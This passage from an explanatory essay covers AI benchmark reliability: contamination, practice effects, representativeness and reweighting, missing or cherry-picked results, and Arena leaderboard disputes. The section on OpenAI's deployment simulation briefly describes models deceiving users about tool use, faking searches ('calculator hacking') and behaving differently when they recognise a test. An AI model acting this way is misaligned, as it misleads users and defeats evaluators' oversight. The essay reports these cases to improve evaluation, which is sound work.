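If evaluators know which items a model has seen, they can drop them and score the model on the rest. As with faulty items, this can change the test's difficulty, since items that have spread widely online may be older and easier than the others. Suppose a model saw 200 of 1,000 items. Without exposure, it would have got 85% of those 200 right and 70% of the other 800, for a score of 73%. With exposure, it gets 97% of the 200 right and scores 75.4%. Dropping the 200 items lowers the score to 70%, which is 3 points too low instead of 2.4 points too high.

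Results from a model that has seen none of the test can show whether the seen and clean items differ in difficulty, and so whether the clean items need reweighting. To compare several models, evaluators should drop every item that any of them has seen, so that all the models are scored on the same items.

Sequestered tests avoid this problem by keeping items away from developers from the start. NIST announced one such program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data providers contribute a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The program started with three tests and results from a single model, so it can't yet show whether sequestering changes rankings. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets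 and domains.

The first AITE tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Sequestering the test data doesn't prevent developers from training for the test task, because each AITE task comes with a specification and they can prepare a model with similar data.

### Giving every model the same practice

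Another approach is to accept that some models are better prepared than others and give them all the same training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released in 2025. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, 1,464 copies in total, and then ran them on the test sets.

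Kendall's tau measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Without practice, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With practice, it rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs. Tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two math benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

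Unequal preparation is a plausible reason for much of the original disagreement, but better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. Practice could remove real differences in what models can do without further training. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the shared order may largely reflect size. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as scores that did not improve for more than a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have made the method look somewhat better than it would on benchmarks in general.

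Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, which is useful to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. The score without practice is more useful to someone who will use the model as it is.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned copies of the same small math model, each on 1,000 examples from a different dataset. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

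Their alternative needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model generates several solutions to each question, and a solution earns a reward if its answer matches the majority answer. Using a different labelled example changed accuracy by less than one point.

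Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but this lead almost vanished after all the models were trained on the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in testing conditions, since the published scores came from several papers. Still, the result suggests that much of the improvement came from familiarity with the task.

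Practising on the test questions could itself inflate scores. To check this, the researchers let models practise on one half of MATH500 and tested them on the other. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But this check can't detect earlier exposure, because a model may already have memorized items in both halves. Giving models equal practice therefore corrects for training on the test task but doesn't correct for leaked items.

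### The case for trusting rankings

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on test-task training and equal practice, argues that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring their absolute performance. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. His evidence comes mostly from image classification. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

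The ImageNet re-test also supports him. On average, a model's accuracy on the new images followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}.$$

Two models on this line keep their order, and the gap between them grows by 11%. The absolute scores were much less stable. The best model's score on a standard measure fell from 83% to 72% on new images, so the old score was a poor predictor of accuracy on those images.

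However, the leading model fell to third, and the fourth-placed model rose to first. They had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. The re-test therefore supports ranking models that are several points apart, but not picking a winner among models with nearly equal scores.

In the paraphrase study, Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This gives only limited support to the claim that rankings hold up when models have seen the test. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far enough apart that a moderate change in scores would not reverse their order. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 would still mean that about 28 of the 561 pairs had switched order. Rewording also leaves the substance of each question unchanged, so a model that gained from memorizing the originals may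 keep some of its advantage.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about Hardt's new book, describes him as believing that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. His essay points out that evaluators of language models don't know what the models trained on. The ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same training images, so their preparation was far more equal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* likewise argues that a benchmark's ranking of models needs different evidence than its absolute scores do.

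### When rankings fail

The smaller the true gap between two models, the less unequal exposure it takes to reverse their ranking. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than B, but only B has seen some of the test items, and its accuracy on those rises by 35 points. B overtakes A once it has seen more than 11.4% of the test, which means at least 58 items on a 500-item test. If A's lead were one point, 15 items would be enough.

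When models are nearly tied, chance can decide which one ranks first and inflate its score, even without contamination. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a 500-item test with independent chance errors. The top score will average about 82.8%. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this overstatement the winner's curse and estimates that halving it takes about four times as many items. In the example, 2,000 items would lower the average top score to 81.4%. The paper proposes a method, RULER, that adjusts scores for this effect and groups models into tiers when the data can't separate them.

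Combining several tasks into one ranking can make the ranking unstable in another way. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard uses the average rank on three tasks. B beats A on two tasks and A beats B on the third, so B leads. Two weaker models then join, and both score between A and B on the third task and below both on the others. B's ranks go from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 1 and 4, while A's stay at 2, 2 and 1. A now leads, even though neither A's nor B's scores changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this particular reversal.

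Deliberate tuning to one test is harder to correct for. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies developers who adapt their investments to how a leaderboard evaluates models. If such tuning lifts a weaker model B above a stronger model A, new items in the same format might give the same result, because B has learned the format and not just the old items. To find out whether B is better at the underlying skill, an evaluator would need to test it in a format neither developer had prepared for, or give both models enough practice to make them equally familiar with the original format.

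## What if the test does not resemble the use the conclusion is about?

A test's score can be a poor guide to real use even if the answer key is correct and no model has seen the items. This happens when the items are a poor sample of the target population, or when the test counts something as a success that users would not.

### Which tasks benchmarks favour

Test builders tend to choose tasks that are easy to state and score. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with real-world work. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and used GPT-5 to match each task to occupations and work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. In a check of 90 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and two human annotators was about 90%.

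The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience. A program can check whether code runs correctly, but it can't easily check whether a manager made a good decision.

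How much the skew matters depends on the conclusion. US employment is a sensible comparison for a claim about the whole labour market. But people may use agents far more for programming than for management, so the same benchmarks could match current use more closely. *Working with AI* (2025) describes studies by Anthropic and Google that map conversations with their models to O\*NET tasks. Such records can show what people use AI for. Benchmarks usually measure success more thoroughly, but on hand-made tasks.

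Counting benchmarks can make coverage look better than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 broad work activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. It lists 21 benchmarks under "assisting and caring for others", but nine of those are versions of MMLU. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks covered 85% of work activities, but they counted an activity as covered if even one task matched it.

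Tests can also have the wrong mix of difficulty. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats the average BIG-bench score as a measure of performance on unusual, difficult requests. To estimate performance in everyday use, it suggests combining BIG-bench with a usage-weighted benchmark, with BIG-bench's share proportional to how often users make unusual requests.

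### Language and culture

Many developers test models in other languages with translations of MMLU, which was written in English. For *Global MMLU* (2024), professional and community annotators labelled questions by whether answering them required culturally sensitive knowledge, and found that 28% did. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, the vast majority were about North America or Europe. Translation doesn't change what a question is about, so a test in Swahili can still include questions about US law.

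The models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. The skew therefore doesn't shift all models' scores equally, and it can affect comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. The models in that study are now old, but the same imbalance affects any newer model tested on the same questions.

*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two remedies. Annotators can label the culturally sensitive items in a translated test, as in *Global MMLU*, or builders can start from local exams, as the INCLUDE benchmark does. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, instead removed every item that GPT-4o flagged as culturally sensitive. Human experts flagged significantly fewer items, so *MuBench* probably discarded some that were not culturally sensitive.

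Removing these items makes comparisons between languages fairer, but it leaves fewer questions about religion and regional knowledge, which real users may ask about. Local exams add such questions but make scores harder to compare across languages, because each language has different items.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In a real software project, a patch that passes SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests would still need approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, studied how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and merging one means accepting it.

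The patches came from five models, released between 2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this inconsistency.

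After the adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted figure is better if the maintainers were inconsistent, but if the projects' standards have risen since they merged the human patches, the unadjusted figure describes what would happen today.

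With 47 patches, the 68% has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, but it would be 62% if the true baseline were 55%, or 42% if it were 81%.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, the tests had rejected an acceptable patch on only one. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

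Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models, so judging patches by maintainer review instead of tests could change how the models rank as well as their scores. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

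The evidence about the trend is weak. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The tasks were also small, since the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The gap could be quite different for larger changes or newer models.

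### How reweighting works

If a test has the wrong mix of items, an evaluator can sometimes correct the score without testing the model again. Reweighting takes four steps:

1. Sort the items into kinds, and calculate the share $t_k$ of the test that belongs to each kind $k$.
2. Estimate the share $q_k$ of the target population that belongs to each kind, for example from usage records.
3. Give every item of kind $k$ the weight $w = q_k/t_k$.
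4. Take the weighted average of the results. This equals $\sum_k q_k\,\hat{a}_k$, where $\hat{a}_k$ is the model's accuracy on items of kind $k$.

Suppose a test has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and a model gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right. Its score is 82%. If half of real use is easy and half is hard, each easy item gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each hard item a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The reweighted score is

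$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 70\%.$$

Reweighting can also change a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 84% of the easy items and 66% of the hard ones right. It scores 80.4% on the test, below the first model's 82%, but its reweighted score is 75%, five points above the first model's.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on the 20 hard items. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would provide about the same precision:

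$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{156.25} = 64.$$

The 100 items therefore carry about as much information as 64 items drawn at random from real use. The formula is approximate because it assumes results vary equally for every kind of item. Here it gives a standard error of 5.7 points, while an exact calculation gives 5.8. The original score had a standard error of only 3.8 points, but it was 12 points too high, so reweighting is worth the loss of precision.

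The loss is much larger when an important kind of use is rare in the test. If only five of the 100 items were hard, the effective sample size would fall to 19, and each hard item would count for a tenth of the score. Collecting more hard items would then help more than any calculation.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests reweighting Arena's prompts to match the intended users and uses, such as businesses and their tasks. This would make the ratings more relevant to a company choosing a model, but the company would need to know which prompts resemble its own work.

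### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if the evaluator has recorded the differences that matter. In the example, the hard items in the test must be like the hard requests in real use. Suppose the hard requests in real use involve much longer documents, and the model gets only 35% of them right. Its overall accuracy in use is then 62.5%, but the reweighted score is still 70%, because the label "hard" doesn't capture document length.

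More detailed labels can help, but they soon divide the test too finely. Five languages, ten subjects and three levels of difficulty make 150 combinations, so a test of 100 items would have no items for at least 50 of them.

Every kind of use must also appear in the test. Suppose 20% of real use is of a kind that the test lacks, and the rest is evenly split between easy and hard. The weight for the absent kind would be $0.2/0$, which has no value. The model's accuracy is 70% on the 80% of use that the test covers, so its overall accuracy must lie between

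$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 56\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 76\%,$$

even before allowing for chance error. An evaluator who ignores the absent kind and reports 70% is assuming that the model does equally well on it. Another thousand easy and hard items wouldn't narrow the range, but 30 items of the absent kind would. Uncertainty about that kind would then add at most 1.8 points to the standard error of the overall score.

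Together, the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied covered only 56.5% of the job categories in the researchers' classification, so no reweighting could make them represent the whole labour market. Reweighting wouldn't close the gap in METR's study either, because the test results don't include maintainers' decisions.

If the evaluator doesn't know how common each kind of case is in real use, it is better to publish the accuracy for each kind separately. Readers can then apply their own weights or look at the lowest figure, as in a worst-case subgroup analysis.

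### Tests drawn from real usage

Another way to match a test to real use is to build it from a sample of that use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly sample user messages from a recent model's conversations, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply.

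An AI judge checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after the model's release. The researchers tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts before looking at the results.

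They compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods made a forecast, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Many of OpenAI's traditional tests also use real messages, so the simulation's advantage probably comes from sampling messages at random instead of choosing difficult ones. Ordinary conversations also look less like tests, which matters if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

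The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, though among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. The same judge measured the forecasts and the outcomes, so agreement between them doesn't show that the judge was right.

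To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own period of use. Replacing the older conversations with these made relatively little difference. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The older conversations were therefore a fairly good sample for this release, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model gains very different abilities.

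Privacy and consent limit which conversations the test can include. The ChatGPT sample contained only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. A forecast from this sample is little evidence about those uses, and reweighting can't fix that if those uses involve kinds of request that the sample lacks.

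Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its one million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. In the main study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is close enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which failures are common.

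Errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large on six categories of agent-related misbehaviour as on the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of such work, collected with users' consent.

Real usage records also can't show how people will use features that don't exist yet. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only after release, when people use the model in the full range of real situations. Random samples can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Evaluators could sample risky conversations more heavily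 and then reweight the results, but this works only if the old conversations include situations that trigger the failure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires representative test data for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Where the purpose requires it, they must reflect the particular places and settings in which the system will operate, and the behaviour found there. The rules cover training data too, but for systems developed without training they apply only to test data. A recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the quality standard to labels.

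These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed both dates, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The original date for the Annex III uses was August 2, 2026.

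Auditors will be able to check some of this. They can have experts relabel a random sample of items to estimate the rate of wrong labels. Six errors among 300 items would suggest a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. They can also compare the languages or age groups in the test with those of the intended users, if someone has recorded them. This is difficult for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, though the Omnibus gives companies more room to process such data to detect bias. If a company reuses public benchmarks, auditors may not be able to establish where the data came from. Eriksson and colleagues found that it is often difficult to trace who collected a benchmark's data, when and how.

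Whether a test is representative enough is harder to judge, because Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently". European technical standards are meant to supply the details. According to the European Commission, manufacturers who rely on such a standard automatically count as complying with the law once the EU has formally cited it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a planned standard, prEN 18284, that will define ways to measure how representative, complete and correct datasets are, including test data.

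In July 2026, a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed prEN 18284 and a companion standard on bias as under development. A year earlier, the convenor of the European working group on both standards had asked for help with measures of bias (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Without agreed measures, companies have to justify their own definition of a representative test, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about the same data.

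## What if some results are missing or only the best are reported?

A test with representative items can still mislead if some of its results are missing from the report. Several common kinds of result are "missing not at random", which means that the chance of a result being missing depends on the result itself.

| What is missing | How the gap arises | Missing not at random? | Effect of ignoring it |
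|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | A server crashes, or an agent gets stuck and runs out of time | Usually not for crashes; yes for stuck agents | Score too high if agents got stuck |
| Refusals | The model declines to answer | Often, because refusals cluster on dangerous items | Ability too high or too low |
| Discarded attempts | A developer tests several runs or variants and keeps the best | Yes | Score too high |
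| Omitted benchmarks | A developer leaves out benchmarks on which its model did badly | Yes | Overall ability too high |
| Dropouts | People leave a study or withhold some of their work from it | Yes, if they expect unusual results | Either direction |

How to score a refusal depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A refusal is a failure to a user who wanted an answer, so no result is missing. But an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed can't learn that from a refusal, and counting it as a failure could make the model look less capable than it is.

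### Bounds

The most cautious way to handle missing results is to assume nothing about them. The evaluator counts every missing result first as a failure and then as a success. If a test has $n$ items, $k$ of them have no result, and the model got $s$ of the others right, its score on the full test must lie between

$$\frac{s}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+k}{n}.$$

OpenAI (2025) tested its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It left out the other 23 because they would not run on its infrastructure. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its score would be 70.0%. Over all 500 tasks, its score would be between 66.8% (334/500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 71.4% (357/500), if it solved them all. The lower bound is further from 70.0% because the model solved more than half of the tasks it was tested on, so counting the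 missing tasks as failures changes its score more than counting them as successes.

The actual score for o3 was 69.1%, according to the technology site Beebom. Its score on all 500 tasks would therefore be between 65.9%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 70.5%, if it passed them all. Beebom gives 63.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google ran all 500 tasks, o3 would be ahead even at 65.9%, but chance or a difference in scaffolds could explain the lead.

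The worst case is unlikely here because the tasks dropped out for technical reasons, not because a model had failed them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar case, where Epoch AI leaves out 16 of 500 tasks for reasons such as tests that need network access. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but expects a far smaller effect because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. If a model solves 387 of the other 484 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 77.4% and 80.6%. If it would also solve those 11, the lower bound rises to 79.6%.

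Bounds on a comparison are twice as wide as bounds on a single score. Suppose one model solves 334 of OpenAI's 477 tasks and another solves 320. The first leads by 14 tasks, but the second might have solved all 23 missing tasks while the first failed them all, or the reverse. On the full 500-task test, the first model's lead could therefore be anywhere from −9 to +37 tasks, or −1.8 to +7.4 percentage points.

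Developers have not always left out the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Comparing two models only on the tasks that both ran avoids missing results, but it requires per-task results for both.

Bounds account only for the missing results, so a claim about generalized accuracy also needs a margin for chance. In the example with 334 solved tasks, adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens the range to between 62.7% and 75.4%.

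### How the best of many variants looks too good

An evaluator has to know how many results are missing to calculate bounds. When a developer discards attempts, readers often don't know how many, but they can work out how much a given number of discarded attempts would matter.

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants of a model that all have the same true accuracy $a$. Each score equals $a + SE \times z$, where $z$ is a chance error from a standard bell curve. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the reader sees $a$ plus the largest of $N$ chance errors. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of the bell curve below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ its height there. The probability that all $N$ errors fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^N$, so the largest error averages

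$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

standard errors. This gives 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

On a 500-item test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of 27 equally accurate variants would therefore score about 83.6% on average. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score runs from 80.4% to 86.8%, which excludes the true accuracy. The interval is valid for a single attempt, but readers can't tell from the published score that there were 26 others.

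The calculation assumes that the variants' chance errors are independent. Errors are correlated when variants answer the same items, so picking the best variant inflates the score less. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would lower it from 3.6 to 2.5 points.

### The dispute over Arena's private tests

The figure of 27 variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena that combined records of about two million votes on 243 models. The researchers found that Meta privately tested the 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten private variants in the same period, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena.

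In an experiment on the live site, Cohere also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap is indeed ordinary chance, since each rating had a margin of about 21 points. But a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from such chance differences, so the objection doesn't answer the concern about selection.

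The more important disagreement is about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for variants of equal quality. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error of a rating from $n$ votes is therefore roughly

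$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error of a rating is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 13. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current policy, the best of 27 would gain about 22.

Real variants differ in quality, and this explains much of the dispute. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes the choice of a better model with the choice of a luckier one. The two can be separated. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best of $N$ beats the average variant by about

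$$m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2},$$

of which the share $SE^2/(\tau^2+SE^2)$ is luck. With 27 variants, a $\tau$ of 20 points and a standard error of 11, the published rating is about 46 points above the average variant's. About 35 of those points are a real improvement and 11 are luck.

LMArena considers the real part a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for comparing which released model wins more votes, but less reassuring for claims about which company builds better models if one company picks from 27 variants and another submits one. LMArena replied that any company may test several variants, but Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies knew this.

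New votes remove the lucky part of a variant's score, but more slowly if the old votes still count. Suppose a variant starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high by luck. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce the expected excess to about 8 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. If only the new votes count, the expected excess is zero from the start.

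Singh and colleagues called for Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing, but they can't stop the test of a public model. If a model had private tests before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

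The study also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The rating method needs enough direct or indirect comparisons to link all the models. If old and new models are rarely compared, their relative ratings become less reliable. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

### Llama 4 and scores from different models

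Meta's entry on Arena in April 2025 was a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and promised to add the downloadable version of Maverick to Arena.

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

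This kind of selection can mislead even when chance doesn't inflate any of the scores. Suppose variant X scores 80% on coding and 60% on chat, and variant Y scores 65% and 75%. A developer that reports X's coding score and Y's chat score shows an average of 77.5%, but each variant averages 70%. Both published scores are accurate, and retesting on the same benchmarks would expose the problem only if the tester used the released model.

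Arena's rules now address part of this problem. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The rule doesn't apply to benchmarks that developers run themselves.

### Indices that join incomplete results

No model has a score on every benchmark, so comparisons across many years have to combine incomplete results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper's data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, so about four-fifths of the scores were missing.

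The method resembles an item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed scores. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties matter, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results for its public index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

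This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, and model B scores 50% on one with a difficulty of 2.5. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, A's capability is 2.0 and B's is 2.5, so B is stronger despite its lower score. The comparison depends on having other models' scores on both benchmarks, which are used to estimate how much harder the second one is.

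The fit uses only the available scores, so it can overestimate a model's capability if developers publish only their best ones. Suppose a model has ten benchmark results, and specialization makes its apparent capability vary between them with a standard deviation of 0.2. If its developer publishes only the best five, the estimate will be about 0.15 too high. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 a year, so the error would equal about three months of progress.

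Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An estimate based mainly on coding results would therefore overrate them. Selective reporting would also distort rankings if only some developers did it, and trends if it became more common over time.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with the same setup for each model. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and their results stayed very similar when they changed that cutoff. But the cutoff depends only on the number of scores, so a model with many flattering scores would still be included.

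Missing scores also affect the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

Another check is to repeat an analysis with a different index. *Frontier Lag* did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the direction of two main results stayed the same. However, that index covered the models in only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

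### Developers who won't work without AI

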